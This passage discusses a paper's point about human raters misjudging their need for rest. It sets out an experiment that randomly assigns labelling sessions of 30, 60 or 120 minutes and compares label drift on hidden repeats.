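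The paper also cites research showing that people misjudge how much rest they need after continuous work, so letting raters choose their own breaks may not be enough. A company could randomly assign raters to sessions of 30, 60 or 120 minutes and compare how their labels change on hidden repeats. If longer sessions make labels less consistent without pushing them in one direction, the company should shorten sessions or add breaks. If labels move in one direction equally fast in all three groups, shorter sessions alone are unlikely to fix the problem.
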